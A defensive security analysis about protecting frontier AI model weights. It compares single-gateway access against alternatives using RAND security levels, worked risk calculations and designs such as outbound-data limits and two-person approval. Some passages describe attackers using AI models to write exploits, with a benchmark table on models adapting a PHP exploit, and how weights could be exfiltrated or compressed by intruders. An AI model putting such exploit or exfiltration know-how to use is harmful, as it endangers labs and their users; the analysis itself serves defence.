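PHP2Shell is the clearest example of AI helping to find flaws. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* reports that a skilled researcher found them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he could access through a program for vetted researchers. He worked with PHP's developers on a fix, so AI helped the defenders first here. But Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that Amazon recorded attack attempts four days before the disclosure.

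The Palo Alto intruder struck two days after the disclosure, but Dream dates the intruder's preparations to October 8, almost two weeks before the disclosure, so the two-day gap doesn't show how long the exploit took to write. The intruder's server had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and an attack program set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream has no direct evidence that any of them wrote the exploit. It infers AI help from the style and consistency of about 40 scripts, most of them for use after the break-in.

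The work was hard because each PAN-OS version stores its code at different places in memory. The intruder had built profiles for nine exploitable versions but fully tested only one. Kfir Fleischer of Dream told Cybernews that only about 10% of attempts succeeded and most of the rest timed out (*China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*).

Hacktron tested how well models do this kind of adaptation. It gave five of them a working PHP2Shell exploit and asked them to make it work against a different website.

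| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded in 6 hours 10 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | Ran code on a local copy, but failed against the target after more than 20 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Failed at the first step |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Failed at the first step |

One company ran this test on one target, and every model started from an exploit that a person had supplied. The result suggests the best models can cut days of specialist work to hours. It also makes DeepSeek or Kimi less likely to have built the Palo Alto exploit alone, though the intruder may have used other versions or guided the models closely.

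Volexity judged with medium confidence that UTA0576, the intruder on the Ivanti gateway in October 2026, had used language models to build its tools. This doesn't establish that AI found the flaws. The attack wasn't especially quick either. Nobody has shown that UTA0576 learned of the login bypass from Ivanti's July release, but if it did, it took more than two months to use it.

Verdict's *Google’s threat unit confirms first AI-driven large-scale exploit* reports that in May 2026 Google said with high confidence that an unidentified attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit for a different product, an open-source administration tool. The exploit bypassed the tool's second authentication factor, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google's evidence included long explanatory notes in the code and an invented severity score, both typical of language-model output. These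 are good signs that a model wrote the script, but they don't show how much time this saved the attacker.

Attackers who leave AI to work alone have so far had poor results. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes an operation that Unit 42 uncovered after the attacker's AI agent exposed the server it ran on. The agent chose targets and downloaded public exploits without help, and did in minutes what Unit 42 thought would take people hundreds of hours, but all of its attacks failed. The operator also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and succeeded three times, each time by stealing memory from a NetScaler through CVE-2026-3055.

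The time between patches and exploits was also shrinking before AI could do much of this work. Mandiant estimated that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Two recent NetScaler flaws suggest that attackers' speed still depends in large part on published research. Lupovis recorded attacks on CVE-2026-8451 within a day of Citrix's bulletin, after watchTowr had released a tool for detecting the flaw. Citrix fixed CVE-2026-8452 at about the same time, on June 30 according to Field Effect, but known attacks began only after watchTowr published an exploit 45 days later. If attackers could routinely use AI to turn patches into exploits, someone would probably have exploited the second flaw sooner, unless its "denial of service" label deterred them.

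Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* reported in 2026 that the US national database of flaws was on pace to roughly double its 2025 total, while Bloomberg had found no rise in exploitation. More known flaws mean more patches for labs to install and for attackers to study. A lab that tests each gateway update for a week before installing it should expect that week to become riskier, though the evidence so far doesn't show by how much.

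## Whether one gateway concentrates the risk to model weights

For a lab that guards model weights, "centralization" can mean keeping few copies of the weights, sending all staff through one access path, or buying the same gateway product as many other labs. These choices are independent. A lab could keep a single copy and offer ten ways to reach it, or leave copies on 500 laptops that all connect through one gateway. An argument for one kind of centralization therefore proves little about the others.

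### What RAND recommended in 2024

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND (2024) studied how to stop thieves from copying frontier models. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should stop. For each level they drew up a benchmark, a list of the measures they thought would probably be the minimum needed.

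| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Where the weights are | How staff reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly in ordinary cloud data centers | With an account and a second factor |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Only on servers, never on laptops | From the internal network or through a VPN, with a hardware key |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | In a small number of centrally managed places | Through interfaces that make copying hard |
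| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | In physically separate setups | Through simple, specialized hardware, with a cap on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | On an isolated network or in sealed devices | With almost no outside connection |

RAND favors keeping few copies of the weights because each copy is a separate route to them, and a lab with otherwise excellent security can lose them through one badly protected duplicate. SL2 tolerates untracked copies that researchers make on other servers. At SL3, researchers can't make copies themselves, and several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each new one. A lab can still keep more than one copy, since SL3 allows separate copies for training, research and production, and SL4 allows several protected setups.

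The advice on access paths is more mixed. SL1 calls for limiting the number of ways to log in, because each one can be attacked, and SL2 requires a VPN for remote work that touches the weights. Both measures encourage a lab to use a single entrance. But SL3 also requires two independent security layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND defines a layer as independent if it should hold even after all the others have failed completely. A gateway can count as at most one layer. If an intruder on the lab's gateway could reach the weights without defeating anything else, the lab would not meet SL3, however secure the gateway was.

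RAND's advice on shared products depends on the security level (SL). It tells organizations with modest security budgets to rely on standard products, since homemade ones are more likely to add flaws than remove them. At SL3 and above, it supports more custom work built on established products, and at SL5 it would accept software only from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source. It also warns that a state can find a flaw in widely used software once and use it in many operations.

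### What later standards changed

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renamed the framework's original levels WSL1 to WSL5 and added five levels for the techniques and know-how behind AI models. A lab can gather its weights in one place, but its ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Ideas can also leak when somebody else sees a screen.

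This makes a gateway breach more serious than a study of weights alone would suggest. A gateway that decrypts remote-desktop traffic handles whatever is on every researcher's screen, so an intruder there could collect ideas without reaching the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization, dividing information, people and systems so that few individuals know everything. A single gateway that carries every compartment's traffic would bring the compartments back together in one place.

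*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It prohibits any connection between the protected network and the outside world, which rules out an internet-facing gateway. Staff work from secured offices, which encrypted links can connect to the data centers. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that thanks security executives at OpenAI and Anthropic among its contributors.

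The systems that use the weights directly sit in "weight enclaves", each inside one facility. A lab can have several enclaves but can't connect them directly by network. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so an intruder couldn't send the weights out fast enough to be useful, even if nobody noticed. Links between sites need two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, and the lab should diversify its suppliers for other critical parts where it can.

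RAND's SL5 benchmark already included isolating the weights except in production. Thiergart and colleagues extend the isolation to the surrounding research network and the offices that connect to it. They have in mind a lab that uses its best models internally to automate AI research, and they expect to revise their preliminary draft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers running trained models at SL5 and proposes strict partitions and data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction.

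Some companies use RAND's levels without adopting its lists of measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that aligned its levels with RAND's goals and principles rather than its benchmarks. So readers may learn little from a promise of "SL2" about how many copies of the weights a lab keeps or how its staff connect.

The 2024 benchmarks permit a single internet-facing gateway at the lower security levels, while the 2026 draft rules one out. Both support keeping few copies of the weights, and neither treats one well-guarded entry point as sufficient against state attackers.

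### The argument against the single gateway

The case that a gateway concentrates risk has four premises:

1. All access passes through the gateway.
2. States breach such gateways repeatedly.
3. A breach there leads to the weights.
4. Another arrangement would be safer.

If all four claims are true, the lab should replace its gateway. Some are better supported than others, and the last two depend heavily on how the lab has set up the rest of its systems.

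### "All access passes through the gateway"

The hypothetical lab's design comes close to concentrating the risk in one gateway, because all 500 researchers log in through a single NetScaler. Other organizations that follow RAND's SL2 advice will tend to build something similar.

Yet people and programs reach the systems around the weights in other ways. Technicians work inside the data center, suppliers maintain equipment, and customers send questions to the models through a public interface. Many of the 38 methods on RAND's list don't involve a gateway, so even a perfect one wouldn't stop them. A spy could bribe an employee, tamper with a component before delivery or find a forgotten copy of the weights.

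The premise holds if limited to remote staff access. One flaw in the gateway can expose all 500 researchers' accounts at once, which is a real concentration of risk. That doesn't show that most of the risk to the weights lies at the gateway, and nobody has published a measurement of the gateway's share.

### "States breach such gateways repeatedly"

The campaigns since 2020 support this, most clearly those against Ivanti's gateways. RAND explains that states keep investing in such flaws because, although finding one in a common product is expensive, using it against each additional victim costs very little. RAND's SL4 is meant to protect against attackers of this kind, including leading cyber powers that can each run more than 100 such operations a year.

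A frequently attacked product can still be safe for most of its owners, as Ivanti's gateways apparently were in the first weeks of the attacks that began in December 2023. States also have a reason to use secret flaws sparingly, since each use risks exposing the flaw.

That restraint protects unimportant targets much more than important ones. A state that saves its best flaws for a few organizations would probably include a frontier AI lab among them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards, lists highly capable states among the expected attackers of AI data centers. The number of known victims is also a minimum. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, although outsiders can't check this.

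So the premise has good support for gateways in general, but we can't derive a yearly probability for one lab from it. Any such number, including the 20% used below, is a guess.

### "A breach there leads to the weights"

After breaching MITRE's Ivanti gateway, an intruder took five days to gain control of the servers behind it. In the BRICKSTORM campaign, intruders used stolen logins to download whole code repositories. If a lab's researchers can read the complete weights file, an intruder using their sessions can too.

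No public case shows an intruder using a gateway to reach a frontier model's weights, and the size of the files is a serious obstacle to theft. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because terabyte-scale files are hard to remove covertly and impossible to memorize.

How hard it is to send the weights out depends on the speed of the lab's outgoing connection. At one gigabit per second, a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send. One of RAND's options for SL3 is a server that lets researchers run any code they like but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the same file would take about 285 years.

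A limit on how much each researcher can extract protects the weights much less if the intruder is on the gateway. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each extract one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. It also advises labs to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. A thief might therefore need only 100 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model.

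Collecting that much with one stolen account would take more than eight years. An intruder who could use all 50 accounts through the gateway would need two months, far less than the 393 days that the BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed on average. Good monitoring might catch 50 accounts that all used their full allowance, but a cap on the total would be more reliable. RAND gives the example of a cap at 1% of the weights' size per year. For a model of this size, the 50 allowances would total 60 times that cap, so a lab that copied both examples would have to reduce the allowances.

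The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Even so, the arithmetic shows that the third premise depends heavily on the lab. It holds if any researcher can copy the weights over a fast connection, but largely fails if the lab tightly caps all outgoing data and the gateway can't change the cap.

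### "Another arrangement would be safer"

Complete isolation would be safer against the attacks in the earlier cases, because outsiders can't exploit a login page they can't reach. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could feasibly use off-the-shelf products and standard practices to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The record of NetScaler and Ivanti gateways since then gives little reason to revise that view.

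But isolation makes work harder, and people may try to get around it. Under the draft rules that Thiergart and colleagues propose, researchers would work in shielded rooms without wireless devices, and nobody could write code interactively inside a weight enclave. They accept that training one model across several sites may become infeasible. RAND found the most disagreement over measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration. If researchers responded by pressing for exceptions or keeping convenient copies elsewhere, the lab might end up less safe than with a well-run gateway.

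The cost alone doesn't refute the premise, since an arrangement can be safer and still not be worth its cost. The risk of workarounds is a better objection, and the lab can meet it only with rules that researchers can work under. Other alternatives fail even if researchers follow the rules. Giving every researcher a separate copy of the weights, for example, removes the central target but would probably be far more dangerous.

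### Why spreading the weights around doesn't help

Spreading assets reduces risk when each failure causes only a small part of the total loss. An investor who owns shares in 500 companies loses about 0.2% of the portfolio if one of them collapses. But a thief who steals one copy of the weights has the whole model, so each additional copy adds another chance of total loss without making any single loss smaller.

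Extra copies of the weights also protect against accidental loss. If a fire destroys one data center, a lab with a second copy elsewhere doesn't have to train the model again. The best number of copies for surviving accidents can therefore be higher than the best number for secrecy.

If the weights were split evenly across 500 machines, rather than copied in full to each, a thief would have to break into many of them. This protection is limited because many models consist partly of separate specialized sections, and RAND warns that a portion of the weights, such as 25%, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

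### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose the lab abandons its cluster and gives each of its 500 researchers a laptop with a full copy of the weights. If each laptop independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance that none of the 500 leaks is 0.995^500, or about 8%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 92%.

In the gateway design, the weights stay on the cluster. If intruders breach the gateway in 20% of years and get from there to the weights 30% of the time, the yearly chance of theft is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. The gateway is 40 times as likely to be breached as any one laptop, but there is only one gateway, and intruders who breach it must still reach the weights.

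Which design is safer depends on the yearly risk per laptop. If that risk is only 0.01%, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 5% and the laptops become slightly safer than the gateway. The two designs are equally risky at about 0.012%, or one leak per 8,100 laptops a year.

That record would be surprising for laptops, which people carry through airports and use for email. RAND notes that a USB cable costing $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The laptop design is also an extreme comparison, because RAND's SL2 benchmark already forbids it. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. This was a personal estimate, because labs don't state their levels publicly.

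Most of the fall from 92% to 6% comes from removing 499 copies, so it is evidence for keeping few copies. To isolate the effect of using a single gateway, the lab has to keep one copy and change only the number of gateways. Suppose it buys a second gateway from another maker and sends half of its researchers through each. If each gateway has the same 6% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of theft rises to about 11.6%, because an intruder can succeed through either one.

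Putting the two gateways in a row lowers the risk, because an intruder then has to breach both rather than either one. If each is breached in 20% of years, both are breached in 20% of 20%, or 4%. With the same 30% chance of getting from there to the weights, the yearly risk falls to 1.2%. This is why the SL5 draft puts two encryption devices from different suppliers on the same link.

### When failures happen together

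The 92% figure depends on the laptops failing independently. But the lab's laptops would run the same operating system and management software, so one flaw could expose all of them in the same week.

If each laptop's total risk stays at 0.5% but some of it comes from events that expose every laptop at once, the chance of at least one leak goes down.

| Share of each laptop's risk that comes from shared events | Yearly chance of at least one leak |
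|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Half | 72% |
| Nine-tenths | 23% |
| All | 0.5% |

In the last row, the laptops behave like a single machine, all leaking in one year out of 200 and none in the other 199. The first calculation therefore overstates the laptops' danger. But they would match the gateway's 6% only if about 98% of their risk came from shared events, and theft, infected attachments and careless owners affect laptops one at a time.

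Shared events can also add to the risk if the original estimate left them out. In the favorable case of 0.01% per laptop, the chance of a leak is about 5%. A 2% yearly chance that an intruder takes over the program the lab uses to manage all its laptops would raise that to 6.8%, making the gateway safer again. A shared risk of only 1.2% would be enough to cancel the laptops' advantage. APT41 attacked this kind of management program in 2020.

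The gateway calculation also relies on a hidden assumption that barriers fail independently. The 30% chance of getting from the gateway to the weights could describe two barriers that each fail 55% of the time, since 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30. But if one stolen administrator password opens both, the intruder gets through 55% of the time and the yearly risk rises from 6% to 11%. RAND's insistence on independent layers addresses this problem.

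The kind of intruder also affects both stages. A group with a zero-day for the gateway is more likely than an ordinary criminal to have another for the next barrier, as Armory Castle did in 2026 when it moved from a BeyondTrust appliance to vCenter. A 30% figure based on all gateway intruders would probably be too low for those seeking model weights.

### The laptops that remain

After the lab moves the weights behind a gateway, researchers still need machines to work on. An intruder who controls one of these machines will no longer find a copy of the weights there, but can use the researcher's session. A fair assessment of the risk has to include that access.

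Suppose each of the 500 machines still has a 0.5% yearly chance of a compromise that would have leaked a copy of the weights stored on it. The result then depends on how often an intruder can get from one researcher's session to the complete weights.

| Chance of getting from one researcher's machine to the weights | Yearly risk through the 500 machines | Total with the gateway's 6% |
|---|---|---|
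| 1% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 22% | 27% |
| 30% | 53% | 56% |

The lab's thin clients store little and should be harder to compromise than ordinary laptops, so 0.5% may be too high for them. The table omits insiders, who threaten every design. Still, the gateway design's risk is below the 92% for stored copies in every row, and the gap is much larger when researchers' sessions give little access to the weights.

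In the bottom row, where any researcher can download the weights, the gateway adds only about three percentage points to the risk. Replacing it would barely help, because the researchers' own machines matter more. In the top row, where the lab has already made it hard to copy weights from an individual account, the gateway accounts for most of the remaining risk.

### One flaw, several labs

A common-mode failure is one fault that defeats many protections or organizations at once. If several AI labs use the same gateway, one zero-day could let an attacker into all of them, regardless of what each lab has decided about copies of its weights and the access paths to them.

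Suppose five labs each have a 20% chance of a gateway breach and, if breached, a 30% chance that the intruder reaches the weights. In the first case, the labs use five different products and their breaches are independent. In the second, they share one product, and any flaw that opens one gateway opens all five. In both cases, an intruder's success in getting from the gateway to the weights at one lab is independent of success at the others.

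| Result within a year | Five different gateways | One shared product |
|---|---|---|
| At least one lab loses its weights | 27% | 17% |
| At least two labs do | 3.2% | 9.4% |
| All five do | About 1 in 1.3 million | About 1 in 2,100 |

Sharing a product makes a theft from several labs much more likely but a theft from at least one lab less likely. The average number of labs robbed per year is 0.3 in both versions, and the shared flaw only bunches the thefts together.

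Whether five AI labs are safer sharing one gateway product or using different ones depends on which outcome people fear most. If the main danger is that a hostile state obtains any frontier model, different products are worse, because they give the state more chances and any one lab's model would be enough. If the harm grows with each additional model stolen, or if governments need at least some labs to remain secure, a shared product is worse.

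The comparison holds the breach rate at 20%, which favors the shared product, because a state has more reason to look for a flaw that opens five labs than one that opens a single lab. If this raised the chance of a breach from 20% to 32%, the chance of losing at least one model would be the same in both versions, and the risk of several thefts would be even higher with the shared product. But researchers also examine popular products more closely, which lowers the chance of a breach. No public data show which effect is larger.

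The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that security levels also vary across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A thief who wants any frontier model can target the lab with the weakest security. Two labs with the same gateway can face very different risks, since one may have strong barriers behind it and the other almost none.

There seems to be no public record of which gateways the leading labs use, so the size of this problem is unknown. Using different brands wouldn't guarantee that labs avoid the same flaws, because rival products can share components, as PHP2Shell showed. RAND gives a similar example in OpenSSL, encryption software used in a huge range of products, in which researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years. To avoid shared flaws, labs would have to compare the components inside their gateways, which customers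 can barely inspect.

If labs share a gateway product, one that discovers a flaw can warn the others, as long as it does so quickly. But they would all have to disconnect their gateways at the same time, and they would need the same vendor's engineers to help copy their appliances' memory. During a mass attack, thousands of other customers would also be waiting for those engineers.

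## Access designs that limit what a gateway breach yields

The lab can't buy a gateway that nobody will ever break into, but it can limit what an intruder gains by breaching one. Some designs make the gateway harder to reach or less useful as a route into the internal network. Others protect the weights from an intruder who is already inside that network.

### Official advice to replace SSL VPNs

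NetScaler Gateway and Ivanti Connect Secure are SSL VPNs, which carry remote traffic inside TLS (formerly SSL), the encryption that websites use. There is no common standard for building them, so each vendor has written its own implementation. TechRadar's *Norway tells businesses to replace their SSL VPN* links this to numerous flaws over the years.

In 2021, NSA and CISA advised against SSL VPNs. They warned that custom features add risk even when the encryption is sound, according to ITPro's *NSA and CISA offer new security guidance for VPNs*. They recommended instead IPsec with IKE, a pair of published standards for encrypting a connection and agreeing on its keys.

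Norway's National Cyber Security Centre gave the same advice in 2024 because the flaws were severe and attackers had exploited them so often. SoS-VO's *Norway Recommends Replacing SSL VPN to Prevent Breaches* reports that the center wanted critical infrastructure and organizations under the country's Safety Act to switch by the end of that year. Everyone else had until 2025. CyberMaterial noted that the center accepted that IPsec has flaws too, but thought it leaves outsiders much less to attack.

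That seems right but incomplete. An IPsec gateway doesn't need a public web portal, so it wouldn't have had the bookmark script that intruders abused in 2020. But it still has to exchange opening messages with clients it hasn't authenticated, and CVE-2026-88772 was a flaw in NetScaler's code for handling such messages. Changing the protocol also doesn't change what the gateway holds or what it can connect to.

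In June 2024, CISA published *Modern Approaches to Network Access Security* with the FBI and agencies from New Zealand and Canada. *Modern Approaches* counts more than 22 exploited flaws related to VPN compromise, and uses the Ivanti attacks and Citrix Bleed as examples. It urges organizations to move toward "zero trust", in which being inside the network doesn't by itself give a user or machine access, and each request is checked separately.

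CISA's February 2026 directive, BOD 26-02, addresses the narrower problem of edge devices that no longer get security updates. Federal civilian agencies have to find and replace them within 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* describes deadlines spread over 24 months. US agencies and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warn in a joint fact sheet that state hackers use such devices, including VPN gateways, to enter networks and stay there.

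Replacing unsupported appliances is sensible, but it wouldn't have stopped intruders who used zero-days against fully updated ones. A supported appliance can also contain unsupported software, as Palo Alto's firewalls did with an unsupported version of PHP.

### Access to one application at a time

An identity-aware proxy is a server that connects each user to particular applications instead of to the network behind them. When a researcher at the lab tries to open the code store, for example, the proxy sends her to the identity provider, which checks her hardware key. The proxy also confirms that the lab manages her machine, then checks whether her account may use the code store. If so, it forwards her requests to that application only. The process repeats when she opens a second application. CISA calls the proxy an access broker and says that users should also have to reauthenticate periodically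 during a session.

Limiting each researcher to a list of approved applications greatly reduces the value of a stolen session. The intruder can reach only the applications on that researcher's list and can't search the network for vCenter or the directory. Such a rule might have kept the hijacked sessions at MITRE out of the VMware environment. But if one of the listed applications can read the weights, the intruder can use it to read them too.

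The proxy also has to face the internet, so it can have the same kinds of pre-login flaws as a gateway. An intruder with root access to it can ignore the list, because the proxy can connect to every application. Each application must therefore check the identity provider's signed statement itself, just as the lab's desktops do behind a gateway. Robert Costello of the Merlin Group similarly told SC Media after the October 2026 Ivanti attacks that owners should build in zero trust "throughout systems, not just at the edge".

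The lab now depends on the identity provider and on the people who can edit the lists.

### Keeping strangers away from the gateway

A pre-login attack works only if the attacker can send data to the gateway. The lab could put a certificate in the security chip of each researcher's thin client and place a small filter in front of the gateway to drop connections from any other machine. Or it could take the gateway off the internet and make it reachable only through a private network that a telecoms company extends to the places where researchers work.

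The filter has to be a separate device from the gateway. If the gateway checked the certificates itself, it would first have to process messages from an unverified client, and an attack like the one that exploited CVE-2026-88772 could succeed before the check was complete. The filter should also do very little besides check certificates, since it is now exposed to the internet in the gateway's place.

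Of the designs that concern the gateway itself, this one probably helps most against zero-days, because it works even if nobody knows about the flaw. APT41's test commands in 2020 would have received no response. The lab would also have had much less reason to lock out its staff on the last weekend of September 2026, when owners were disconnecting their NetScalers because of private warnings.

It helps less against an attacker targeting this lab in particular, who can first break into a researcher's machine and attack the gateway from there. If each of the 500 machines has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, the invented figure used earlier, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be. Thin clients should be compromised less often, but a patient state needs to get into only one of them.

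Limiting access to enrolled machines makes control of the enrollment system very valuable, because whoever has it can enroll a machine of their own. The limit also makes daily work less convenient, since a researcher whose thin client breaks at a conference can't switch to a colleague's laptop.

### Two gateways from different vendors

If the lab put an Ivanti gateway behind its NetScaler, every connection would have to pass both. Going by the known dates, intruders never had working zero-days for both products at the same time, though they had them for NetScaler for at least 136 days in all and for Ivanti's gateways for at least 103. The periods came closest in 2026, when Citrix released its fixes on September 27 and the first known Ivanti attack followed on October 1.

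This record makes the pair look safer than it would have been. If the lab took a week to install the Citrix fixes, both gateways would have been open to attack from October 1 to October 4. An intruder also wouldn't have needed both flaws on the same day. One who left a web shell on the NetScaler in September could have waited for the Ivanti flaw, since the Citrix patch didn't remove web shells. Exploitation that nobody has dated could also fill some of the gaps.

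Two layers of gateways don't stop an intruder who has a valid login for both, so each layer needs a different login. The outer gateway could accept only machine certificates, so it never handles passwords, while the inner one relies on an identity provider and hardware keys. If both gateways trust the same identity provider, anyone who has its signing key can get through both.

Thiergart and colleagues base their requirement for paired encryption devices on the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two" practice. The federal guidance they build on warns that more variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. That complexity would have affected the lab in the fall of 2026, when, depending on its settings, it could have faced three emergency upgrades on the NetScaler and two on the Ivanti gateway in about five weeks. Each outage would have cut off all 500 researchers.

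### Letting the vendor run the gateway

In September 2026, Citrix upgraded its own cloud services itself, so customers of those services had no patch to install. By contrast, when Kevin Beaumont checked exposed appliances soon after the fixes were released, fewer than one in ten had them.

A vendor-run gateway therefore shortens exposure after a fix exists. For a lab that takes a week to install each update, it would have removed about 35 days of exposure to the Citrix zero-days since 2020. It is less clear whether it would have shortened the 136 days of exposure before the fixes. A vendor may be able to repair its own servers before it tells the public, but TechCentral.ie gives no date for Citrix's upgrades, so they may have come weeks after the first attacks.

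Vendor hosting doesn't keep state hackers away either. In August 2026, Armory Castle attacked two instances of BeyondTrust's remote-support product, one of which BeyondTrust hosted.

The lab also gives up much of its ability to investigate. It can't copy the memory of a machine in someone else's cloud, rebuild it from clean media or decide when to disconnect it, so several steps of the eviction checklist would depend on the vendor. The vendor's administrators could also get at researchers' sessions. If the service has a shared control system, a break-in there could expose many customers at once.

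US government policy is moving toward cloud-based access. In June 2026, CISA published guidance to help federal agencies adopt secure access service edge (SASE), a cloud service that combines networking with access checks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust*, SASE would replace an older model in which agencies sent all their internet traffic through a small number of central access points. Agencies would depend less on those access points and more on the provider. Some of these services also decrypt traffic to inspect it. For email and office documents, faster patching may well be worth the extra trust in the provider. That trust is harder to justify for sessions that can reach model weights, because the lab would be exposing the contents of those sessions to another company.

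### A separate path for anything that can read the weights

Most of the lab's researchers need to run experiments and see results, but far fewer need a program that can open the complete weights file. If 20 of the 500 do, the lab could require those 20 to work with the weights from an office, on machines with no connection to the gateway or to vCenter. The other 480 could keep using the gateway.

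An intruder on the gateway would then have no network route to the weights, even with passwords or tokens stolen from it. The number of machines that matter also falls, from 500 to 20. With the same 0.5% yearly risk per machine, the chance that an intruder compromises at least one machine in a year is about 9.5% for 20 machines, compared with 92% for 500. The benefit could be larger, because office machines that never connect to the internet are harder to attack than machines in people's homes.

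Researchers still have to send code across the separation and get results back, so its protection depends on how well the lab controls those crossings. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run next to the weights, and outside data waits in an isolated staging area until the lab has screened it. An intruder could still change a researcher's code on her ordinary desktop before anyone tests it, so the lab has to be able to trust its testers and signing system. Thiergart and colleagues regard reliable detection of malicious training data as unsolved.

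CISA describes a way to let outsiders see into a protected network without a normal connection. One-way hardware sends screen images out to a remote technician, who tells on-site staff what to do. In a second version, keystrokes and mouse movements travel in through a separate controlled channel. On-site staff can also have a physical switch that allows ordinary remote access for a limited time. CISA says this protects better than software alone. The claim is plausible, though its source is Waterfall Security, which makes one-way hardware and contributed to CISA's guide.

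The lab could use the same arrangement for data center maintenance. It would still need to protect the screen images, because an intruder who intercepted them could see whatever was on display, and any channel that carries images out can also carry other data.

None of this protects the ideas that the 480 researchers on the ordinary path still have on their screens.

### Approval by two people

A stolen session is less useful to an attacker if copying the weights takes two people. When a researcher asks to move a copy, the storage system withholds the decryption key until a second person has reviewed what she wants to move and where. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this through cryptography, for example by splitting the key so that neither person's part works without the other. At least one of the two people has to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

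Two-person approval fails if both people connect through the same gateway, because an intruder there could make the request from one stolen session and approve it from another. The second person therefore needs a separate device that shows the details of the request and signs them with a hardware key that the gateway never handles. Even then, people who approve dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them.

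Programs are a bigger gap in two-person approval, because training runs and the servers that answer customers' questions have to load the weights constantly, and no lab could ask two people to approve each load. An intruder who takes over one of those programs has the weights in memory without needing anyone's approval. Two-person approval is therefore useful against stolen accounts and dishonest employees, but much less useful against someone who controls the machines. It also gives attackers a reason to target the approval system and whoever administers it.

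### A hardware limit on outgoing data

The last design assumes that all other defenses have failed and an intruder can read the weights. If the only connection out of the weight store is very slow, stealing them takes a long time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests physically limiting the connection's speed to a rate at which the weights can still be copied, but copying takes long enough for someone to notice.

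If the lab's weights fill one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the limit is one megabit per second, sending them takes about 93 days. The table gives the time for slower limits and for smaller copies, since a thief may be able to compress the weights first.

| Outbound limit | Allowed per day | Full terabyte | Copy one-tenth the size | Copy one-hundredth the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 GB | 93 days | 9 days | 22 hours |
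| 100 kilobits per second | 1.1 GB | 2.5 years | 93 days | 9 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 108 MB | 25 years | 2.5 years | 93 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | 10.8 MB | 254 years | 25 years | 2.5 years |

The scenario in the last column is plausible. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, though its main tests used models much smaller than frontier ones.

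Sending the full terabyte at one megabit per second takes 93 days, which is longer than any zero-day period with known dates for these gateways. The longest was 59 days. But closing the flaw doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so it is better to compare the 93 days with how long intruders go undetected. The intruder at MITRE stayed for about three months, roughly the time needed to send the terabyte. BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average, long enough to send it four times.

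Requiring a theft to take at least 393 days leaves too little margin. If discovery is equally likely on every day and takes 393 days on average, an intruder who needs 393 days still has a 37% chance of finishing first. To bring that chance down to 1%, the theft has to take about five years. For a 10-gigabyte copy, a hundredth of the full size, the limit would then be about 5.5 megabytes a day, or roughly 1,800 words of plain text for each of 500 researchers.

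Faster detection would allow a much looser limit. If alarms on the weight store cut the average time to discovery to ten days, the limit would only need to make a theft take 44 days for the same 1% chance. The lab could then allow about 230 megabytes a day, or some 76,000 words per researcher. A large improvement seems realistic because the 393-day average comes from companies that mostly weren't watching one small, well-defined exit.

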